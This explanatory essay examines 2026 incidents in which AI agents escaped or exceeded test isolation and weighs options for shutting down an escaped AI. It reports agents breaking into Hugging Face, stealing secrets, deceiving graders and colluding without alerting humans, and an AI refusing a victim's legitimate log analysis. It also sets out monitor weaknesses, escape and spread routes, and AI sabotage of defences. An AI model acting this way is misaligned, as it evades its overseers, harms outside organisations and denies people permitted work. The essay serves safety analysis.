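In the hours after the alert, the models gained access to more of OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the company's security monitoring tool. They also solved one of the problems in the test three minutes before responders began to shut it down.

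The eleven and a half days don't include several earlier warnings. Models in training first reached the internet without permission on May 26, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed around that time. On June 27, staff investigating a monitoring alert found unusual activity by the agents but decided the test could continue. Stopping it then would have interrupted the models two weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems.

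OpenAI got another chance on July 5, when responders investigating a system failure found that agents had gained far more access than they should have. The company made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The models were back online within about a day.

OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem well before July 19, but the information did not reach the people who could have understood and acted on it. The report says the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped how significant the agents' activity was. OpenAI now has monitors that read the models' reasoning, and it claims they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion at Hugging Face. A day would have been enough at the speed of July 19. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

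OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to deceive the automatic graders about how they had obtained their answers, but found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. An AI that wanted to remain undetected might have stayed online for much longer.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

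Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test. That search missed some transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth case in August, about seven months after it occurred in January. It then extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

OpenAI's eleven and a half days were quick by these standards. Nobody at Anthropic was watching for an AI reaching the internet in tests that were supposed to be offline, and the affected organisations don't seem to have traced the activity to Anthropic either.

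Models also caused trouble when people had deliberately connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

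On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported further incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions, including some on paid data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and described the real-world impact as minimal. It considered these cases much less severe than those it reported in July and September.

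One of the forms sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model landed on a page about the murder and submitted the tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but did not mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

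Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This is a much broader measure than correcting the instructions for one test, which suggests that the company didn't trust itself to list in advance everything a connected model should not do. The suspension doesn't isolate the models that Anthropic's staff and customers use for their work.

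### Whether isolation is impossible or was done badly

Most of these cases don't show whether an AI can break through a well-made barrier. AISI deliberately connected Claude, as did Anthropic in the test that led to the police tip. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity cases, the barrier was missing because of a mistake. Only OpenAI's models are known to have broken through a barrier meant to contain them.

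OpenAI had called its test environment "highly isolated", but the environment allowed a narrow kind of network use that the tests required. It was therefore not air-gapped, so the incident doesn't show that an AI could escape an air gap. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the incident a failure of ordinary security and argues that OpenAI had not designed the environment to hold hostile software. Web browser designers, for example, have long assumed that any single barrier will eventually fail, and have added other defences to limit the damage.

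Anthropic's records are some evidence that better isolation works. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports searching recent internal tests of unreleased models for escapes. In tests that used its own isolation tools, it found no case of a model breaking through them to reach outside resources. It did find that models had exploited configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. This is only weak evidence about more capable models, which may find flaws that present models miss.

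Some security specialists now recommend real air gaps. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture says that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore", because agents will look for weaknesses in each layer of protection. This seems practical for tests of dangerous abilities, since a developer can copy the necessary software onto separate machines beforehand and the main output it needs to retrieve is a score.

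An air gap is much harder to combine with AI that does AI research. The developer could supply an isolated AI with research papers, code and plenty of compute, but it would want the results. If these include thousands of lines of code or the training data for the next model, no human could check everything closely, and Alfonseca and colleagues' proof rules out a perfect automatic check. The AI could then influence outside systems without a network connection.

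Isolation also has to work every time. If a developer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake each time it set up a test, it would have a 63% chance of making at least one over 10,000 tests. Most such mistakes would do no harm if the model did not try to use them. Extra layers of protection help, as long as no single mistake disables them all.

The AI's own inclinations therefore affect how good the isolation has to be. OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and CyberScoop reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. In later tests, using the instructions and software set-up of OpenAI's public products could reduce the models' tendency to break into the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. That would make accidents rarer, but it offers less protection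 against a model that behaves well only when it expects misbehaviour to be caught.

The 2026 cases support isolating an AI during short, dangerous tests more than they support running a company's best AI offline. A developer can keep a model offline if it accepts slower research and gives up most of the model's commercial use. That is a large sacrifice when the nearest rival is only weeks behind and the danger may not materialise.

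## Shutting down an AI that has escaped

OpenAI could stop the models that had broken into Hugging Face because they were still running on its own machines. Shutdown becomes much harder once an AI has copied its weights to computers that its developer doesn't control. Responders' options then depend on what the AI needs to keep running and who can take those things away.

### What an escaped AI needs

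Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, electricity, robots and factories. He thinks some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. An AI that exists only as software could manage for a while with suitable chips, electricity and a network connection. It would also need money or an account to rent computers, or login details for someone else's computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore suggests stricter identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms.

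Running a model takes far less compute than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training data, and running the model takes about two per parameter for every token it processes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, so finishing in a month would take nearly 6,000 such chips.

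Once trained, the model needs only 2 × 10^11 operations per token, which the same chip can perform in half a millisecond. Memory is usually the tighter limit, but one or two large chips can hold a model of this size. The chips that trained it could therefore run thousands of copies, and a small server room could run one. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, that the places able to run a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

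Smaller models need even less hardware. Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote in November about running a 27-billion-parameter model on his laptop. The most capable models are too large for that, but each improvement in efficiency lets more machines run a model of a given ability.

### Where the copies are running

Shutdown is easiest if the AI is running in a few data centres that responders can identify. Barnett and colleagues consider this case relatively straightforward technically, since staff there can switch the machines off. An AI running on many rented servers is harder to stop. A cloud company can close an account quickly, but someone first has to work out which accounts the AI is using, and the companies may be in several countries.

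The hardest case is an AI spread over ordinary machines, such as home computers whose owners don't know it is there. Barnett and colleagues think finding all the copies might be effectively impossible, and they don't know whether anyone could shut such a system down. But a large model would have to run in pieces on many home computers, with much slower connections between them than those inside a data centre. Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI running this way might be extremely slow.

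Responders also have to remove copies faster than the AI makes new ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1,000 copies, and that each day responders remove 40% of them and the number remaining then grows by half. The total falls by 10% a day (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9), so responders need over two months to get down to the last copy. If they remove only 30% a day, the total grows (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). But if identity checks reduce the daily increase from 50% to 20%, responders who remove 40% a day get down to the last copy in about three weeks.

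The best time to act is soon after the escape. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable AI has become independent but hasn't yet set up copies elsewhere, so it still relies on computers that responders can identify.

### The steps from monitoring to a power cut

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six escalating steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

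| Step | Action | Who would carry it out | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI's activity | Developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the AI voluntarily and cancel its login details | Developer, cloud company | The AI has accounts or login details that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
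| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the data centre | Network carriers, internet exchanges, owner of the building | Many private companies have to act, any missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut off grid power | Electricity company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers outside the United States |

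There is already evidence that the first two steps are weak. Anthropic tested the automatic monitoring for one of its earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of them every time. For the second step, the software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the login details an agent is using. An operator can block a single request or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. But the operator may not know about everything an agent has collected. In July, OpenAI's models read 956 stored secrets within hours.

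Cutting the power matters only if the earlier steps fail. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons they might: the developer refuses to act, the developer can't act, the AI has turned the developer's own systems against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could deliberately cause all four, for example by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown. All four may therefore be much more likely to happen together than if they were independent accidents.

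The main example is an agent at a mid-sized firm. The firm licenses a leading closed model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The original developer controls neither the finished agent nor the hardware, so it can't shut the agent down. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more login details under the firm's verified account, and nobody has a complete list of them. It also extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual because the agent feeds it false logs.

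Three options remain in this example. The data centre's operator could switch off the machines, network companies could cut the connections, or the electricity company could cut the power.

### Why American authorities can't quickly cut the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if cutting the power became necessary, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the electricity grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for software in one building endangering people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere while the case was going on.

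The building might also keep running without the grid, because data centres have their own backup power. This kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues therefore regard a court order as the realistic route to a shutdown if companies won't act voluntarily, and cutting grid power as a weak last resort.

This legal problem is most serious for moderate dangers. If an AI threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the law. If the data centre's operator believed the warning and wanted to help, nobody would need a court order. The difficulty arises when the operator is unconvinced, unreachable or worried about being sued by customers. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that better law would not be enough against an AI that can move to new machines faster than people can find it and issue an order.

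They criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out that decision. One proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu helped to introduce. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an article opposing the bill, describes it as part of a bipartisan effort to make companies build a kill switch into their systems. Such a switch could help with the mid-sized firm's agent if it still worked after the firm had modified the model and moved it to other hardware, but the AI would have a reason to disable the switch.

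### How the government took Claude Fable 5 offline

The US government can act much faster when the company that runs a model cooperates. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

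The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26, the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws, not because anyone had lost control of the model. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is correct, the order removed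 a model from the market for something other available models could do.

Anthropic trained an additional safeguard that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government dropped its restrictions after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The suspension shows that the government has considerable power over a company that obeys. Officials didn't have to find any servers or ask an electricity company for help. They used export controls, which restrict who can receive a technology. Anthropic also had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Fortune (2026) notes that the company relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about the government turning off its models again.

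The same order would have done little against an escaped AI. Anthropic cut off access to a model on systems it controlled, the third step of the ladder, but it could not have done this to a copy running on someone else's machines. The case also shows how much a mistaken or excessive order could hurt a developer with a short lead. Eighteen days is slightly longer than the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5.

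### Shutting down the internet

Responders would need broader measures if copies of the AI had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines measures that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. It considers them only for an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, because the measures themselves would cause enormous damage.

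The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and to prevent existing copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to carry out such a shutdown.

One way to cut off an escaped AI is to interfere with internet routing. The internet consists of many separate networks, which announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the large companies that run its backbone withdrew their announcements at the same time, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Automatic systems at other networks might also detect the change and reverse it.

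Another way is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. At the top of this system are 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this might be the more practical target, but there are nearly 2,000 copies of the root servers around the world. Other computers also store the information for a time, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. The larger problem is that an AI, unlike people, may not need website names, since computers can connect using the numbers alone.

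The remaining option is to disconnect the equipment physically. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites worldwide, but by one estimate, 50% to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange sites and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. He considers a complete disconnection impossible in any useful time, because private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain.

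A partial shutdown could still slow an AI down, though Gruetzemacher expects the AI would probably keep spreading. The shutdown would also harm people, because factories, banks, emergency services, traffic control and the armed forces all depend on the internet, and few of them have prepared to work without it. None of the three methods would remove copies already running on local machines, and responders would have to find those copies without using the internet.

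### Using an electromagnetic pulse

Vermeer also considers detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage the electronics that an AI runs on. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, the fastest part of which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. The pulse's electric field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. That would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could be enough to destroy small components connected to the antenna.

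Buildings provide some protection. Windowless metal walls reduce the field about tenfold, so the same antenna would pick up only about 50 volts. Many electronic devices also have built-in protection against static electricity. Vermeer expects the materials and designs of large data centres to weaken the pulse considerably. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without causing one. It might damage the electricity grid more reliably than the computers, and damage to the grid could still deprive the AI of power.

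The pulse from a single explosion would also exceed 75% of its maximum field strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them, and nobody knows how long that would take.

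An attack on this scale could easily do more harm to people than to the AI. Hospitals, water supplies and communications need electricity, and people would need computers to fight whatever was left of the AI. If the AI had shielded machines or stored backups, it might recover before people did. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might respond with their own weapons.

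Vermeer therefore doubts that an electromagnetic pulse is workable. If responders know where the AI is running, he thinks they should prefer a less destructive measure, such as cutting power to a group of data centres or a region. American authorities currently have no quick legal way to do even that.

### Accidents, adversaries and switching back on

Gruetzemacher argues that responders need different plans for accidental and adversarial loss of control. When many AI systems cause an accident by reacting to one another, none of them is trying to defeat its operators, so breaking the connections between them should end the problem.

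For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which cut connections automatically and allow operators to restore them quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when conditions become unsafe. A circuit-breaker for AI should leave systems disconnected if the breaker itself fails. Companies and governments could install such devices now without much political difficulty.

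An adversarial AI can adapt to a circuit-breaker and may continue once the connections return. Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures against such an AI. Responders would begin with monitoring and local isolation, affecting no more than a single data centre. The next level would include shutting down parts of networks and denying the AI access to compute. At the highest level, responders would shut down electricity and production, which could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Each increase would require approval from more senior officials, and each measure would stay in force until responders had verified that the threat was gone.

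Stopping the AI's activity doesn't remove its copies. A copy without power or a network connection may start working again when service returns, and an AI that expected a shutdown might have left inactive copies behind. The AI might also have learned from the failed attempt. Responders therefore have to eliminate the copies before they relax their measures.

Verifying that no copies remain would be very difficult, because an inactive copy gives no sign of its presence. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while people check them. Replacing the computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence but would be extremely expensive. Governments could also leave some measures in place indefinitely, such as keeping networks disconnected after restoring electricity. Pressure to declare the search finished would grow the longer people went without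 these services.

### What developers and governments are preparing

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercise sessions in which participants played senior American national security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

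Developers can reduce the need for such measures by reacting faster while an AI is still on their own machines. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rules OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

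Under the new rule, uncertainty among staff would be a reason to pause a test, whereas in June OpenAI employees investigated unusual activity and let the test continue. The target of about an hour in total is much shorter than the five and a half hours that responders needed on July 19 after the alert reached them. But models working at the speed of the July intrusion could still take about 160 actions in an hour. Axios reports that OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

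As of August, the monitoring covered reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra, it covered all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. A developer under pressure from rivals might be tempted to spend that compute on research. The 30-minute rule also helps only if the monitoring detects the problem.

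Chips that need a licence to run might stop copies of the AI outside the developer's control. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed such chips in 2024. Refusing to renew a chip's licence would disable the chip once the licence expired, wherever it was. If chips renewed their licences every 30 days, an AI could keep using them for up to 30 days after the authorities decided to stop it. One-hour licences would disable the chips much sooner, but a fault in the licensing system could then quickly shut down hospitals and businesses that relied on them.

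Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank acknowledges that they would need much stronger protection against tampering. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave controls built into chips their lowest rating for technical readiness and data-centre controls their highest. Licensing would also have to cover advanced chips in every country that has them. It would not affect older chips without the mechanism or most home computers, so an AI that had already spread to ordinary machines could keep running.

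Laws that require developers to report incidents could give governments earlier warning. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in 2025, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the US government quickly about significant misuse and ways around its safeguards, but that promise doesn't clearly cover a model acting on its own.

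Reporting deadlines don't help while the developer is unaware of the problem, as OpenAI was for most of the July incident. The victim can sometimes give an earlier warning. Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alert, so an authority that received reports from both victims and developers could have asked every major AI company on July 16 to check its own systems.

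## Whether other developers and their AIs could stop it

Other AI companies could check their own systems, and their AIs might also help to trace an escaped model, repair the software it is attacking and remove its copies. Some writers expect such help to prevent any single AI from taking over, as long as several developers remain close in capability.

### The balance-of-power argument

An escaped AI has only the computers, money and human helpers it can get by theft or deception. The defenders can use whole data centres openly, buy more chips, and walk into a building to switch off the machines inside. The owners of computers it has broken into can let the defenders read their logs. Its developer still has the model's weights, so researchers can study how another copy behaves in isolation. If the defenders also have AIs about as able as the escaped one, it is hard to see how the escaped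 AI could win.

Robin Hanson made an economic version of this argument in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He expects many organisations to supply many AIs, and the best AI in each area to have "many similarly able competitors" (quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk*, 2023). He thinks law and competition would push suppliers to make their AIs behave lawfully and give customers what they want. He accepts that firms sometimes cheat customers in ways the customers can't see, but he thinks this is rare.

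The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that collusion among AIs against people tends to get harder as the AIs become more numerous and as their knowledge and roles become more diverse (the chapter is reprinted in his *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*). For example, a developer can have one AI audit another's work. His claim is about AIs that answer questions, which have fewer chances to plot than agents with internet access. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared well-behaved AIs to a police force that would stop the badly behaved ones.

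*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies the argument to the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, finds this inconsistent. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. He thinks defence is unrealistic only if one side gets very far ahead of everyone else.

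The argument that other developers and their AIs could stop a misbehaving AI depends on four conditions. The capability gap between that AI and the defending AIs has to be small, and the defending AIs have to do what people want. Defence must not be much harder than attack. The defenders also have to share what they know while it is still useful.

### A defender four months behind

Suppose an AI escapes from the leading developer, and the best AI the defenders still have is four months behind it. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, the recent doubling time for AI time horizons, the escaped AI is about 2.2 times as able (2^(4/3.6)). Suppose also that it has seized 1,000 chips, while the defenders can use 50,000. If the amount of useful work is ability multiplied by compute, the defenders can do about 23 times as much. The escaped AI would match them only if ability doubled about every three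 weeks.

This calculation assumes that many weaker AIs can replace one stronger AI. That is reasonable when the work divides easily, as when thousands of copies each search a different program for flaws. It is less reasonable for a long plan that one AI has to carry through, because the weaker AIs might all fail at the same step. GLM-5.2, for example, was further behind in AISI's long simulated attack than in the short tasks.

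The gap also widens if progress accelerates. Under the formula given earlier, a year before the date T, a leader four months ahead is 1.3 times as able as the follower. One month before T, it is five times as able. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Buterin described the worst case as a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies the leader's compute by 100. A jump that large would more than cancel the defenders' fiftyfold advantage in chips.

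Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, fears that defenders six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine, because building physical infrastructure takes years. Both could be right about different attacks, since a cyberattack can happen before any new factories are built.

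The leads between OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models are already shorter than three months, but the escaped AI might be an internal model with a longer lead.

### Whether the defending AIs would behave well

A close rival is little help if its AI has the same fault. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of leading companies would be training AIs with similar methods and data. He added that contaminated training data has already made one AI act like another.

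A shared fault greatly reduces the value of having several defenders. If three defenders each have a 20% chance of being misaligned, and those chances are independent, all three are misaligned only 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). But if most of the risk comes from a common training method with a 15% chance of misaligning all three at once, all three are misaligned about 15% of the time. Adding a fourth developer that uses the same method would hardly change this figure.

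There is little evidence yet on how often rival developers' models fail together. Defense One (2026) reports July breakouts involving both Anthropic and OpenAI. But only OpenAI's models had to break through a barrier, so the two cases may have different causes.

The OpenAI incident gives some evidence of what AIs do when they see other AIs misbehaving. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), researched on OpenAI's premises, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in.

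Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task. Yet a search of their records found only three to six that considered telling a human, and none that tried. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, but didn't look for one. Others raised the problem on the message board instead. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test so that the others could learn from the result.

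About 95% of the 1,200 agents were copies of one research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident is little evidence of whether another company's AI would have joined in. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Drexler's argument depends on developers giving AIs opposing roles, but these agents all had similar tasks, many of which were impossible to complete as intended. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against relying on copies of a model to report each other than against using a separate model as a guard.

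The group did show some restraint. One agent decided not to take part in the attack. When an agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea because it meant manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. Developers could try to strengthen this tendency by training agents to report misbehaviour and giving them an easy way to do so.

Misaligned AIs with different goals might also cooperate against people. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, thinks several misaligned superintelligences would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. A commenter replied that one of them might do better by siding with people. It would get a third of the gains in a three-way split, but people might offer it 80% for defeating the other two. Thane Ruthenis objected that people couldn't enforce such a deal or trust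 any tool the AI gave them to check it. His objection is weaker for present models, because people still control the machines most of them run on.

A misaligned AI could also weaken the defence without attacking anyone. Demski noted that, if asked to develop protective technology, it could leave out whatever was most likely to stop a takeover. Davidson proposed asking the AI and a group of human experts separately for their 50 best ideas, then looking for good ones that the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubts this would settle much, since people would disagree about whether an omission was suspicious. The comparison also can't reveal an idea that no human expert has had.

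### Whether defence can keep up with attack

Buterin thinks cybersecurity will eventually favour defenders. If good bug-finding AI is widely available, programmers can find the flaws in their software before releasing it. Attackers have the advantage while only they have such an AI.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic offered the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview up to $100 million in credits to search their software for flaws. It used its lead to secure other people's software and gave up sales it could have made in the meantime.

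Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. However, more spending on the search may explain much of the rise in recorded flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found the other flaws Mythos Preview could have found.

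The curl result is encouraging for defenders whose models are a few months behind. If older models can find most of the same flaws, defenders with plenty of compute can remove them before a stronger AI attacks. Mythos Preview improved most clearly at exploiting known flaws, which helps attackers more directly, although it also helps defenders confirm that a flaw is real.

Glasswing gave its participants only a short head start, because GPT-5.5 came out sixteen days later and Fable 5 about two months later. Finding a flaw protects nobody until programmers write a fix and users install it. Publishing the fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts users who are slow to install it at greater risk.

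An attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders have missed. If a system has ten flaws and the defenders have a 90% chance of finding each one, they find all ten only about 35% of the time. With a 99% chance for each, they find all ten about 90% of the time. Extra layers of protection also help, because the attacker has to get through each of them.

Buterin makes a similar case for defending against engineered diseases. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Such measures work only if people adopt them before an attack. Yudkowsky doubts that they would, and asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared.

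Buterin doesn't expect these defences to bring a clean victory. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it has a lot to lose. An escaped AI that expects people to delete it has less to lose, so the same defences might not deter it.

### Whether help arrives in time

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with Claude Fable 5 and an earlier Claude Opus model. Tom's Hardware reports that both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The safeguards had blocked the victim just as they would block an attacker. Hugging Face then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which had no such restrictions.

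GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models but good enough for this job, so defenders don't always need an AI as capable as the attacker's. The case also supports Buterin's view that capable models should spread widely enough to keep a balance of power. Kokotajlo, who disagrees with him on much else, accepts that hostility to open-weight models carries risks. But attackers can use an open-weight model just as freely.

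Closed developers could instead approve trusted defenders before an emergency and give them models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic did something similar when it gave a few partners Mythos 5. This only helps organisations approved before an attack begins, and nobody can be sure in advance which organisations will need these models.

Information about the attacker took longer to arrive than help with the logs. OpenAI did not confirm its role until days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. It agreed to an independent investigation on July 29, and Wijk and colleagues published their detailed findings on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack. The first sets of records they received covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, so they had to request more. Findings that arrive this late are acceptable for learning lessons but come far too late to help stop an attack in progress.

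### Sending one AI to hunt another

Buterin would rather make the world harder to attack ("armor the sheep") than hunt down every dangerous AI. Kokotajlo agrees where this is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be feasible. An AI that has already spread to other people's computers may also have to be hunted.

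Vermeer considers two kinds of AI for this purpose. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing time, leaving less for the escaped AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the escaped AI and remove them. Both would need to be good at breaking into computers. Vermeer thinks people could probably build such tools by then, since the escaped AI would presumably have the same skill.

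Digital vermin would have to adapt quickly enough to survive the escaped AI's countermeasures. They would also take processing time from legitimate programs on the same machines. A built-in kill switch would let people remove the vermin afterwards, but Vermeer warns that the escaped AI might discover the switch and use it first.

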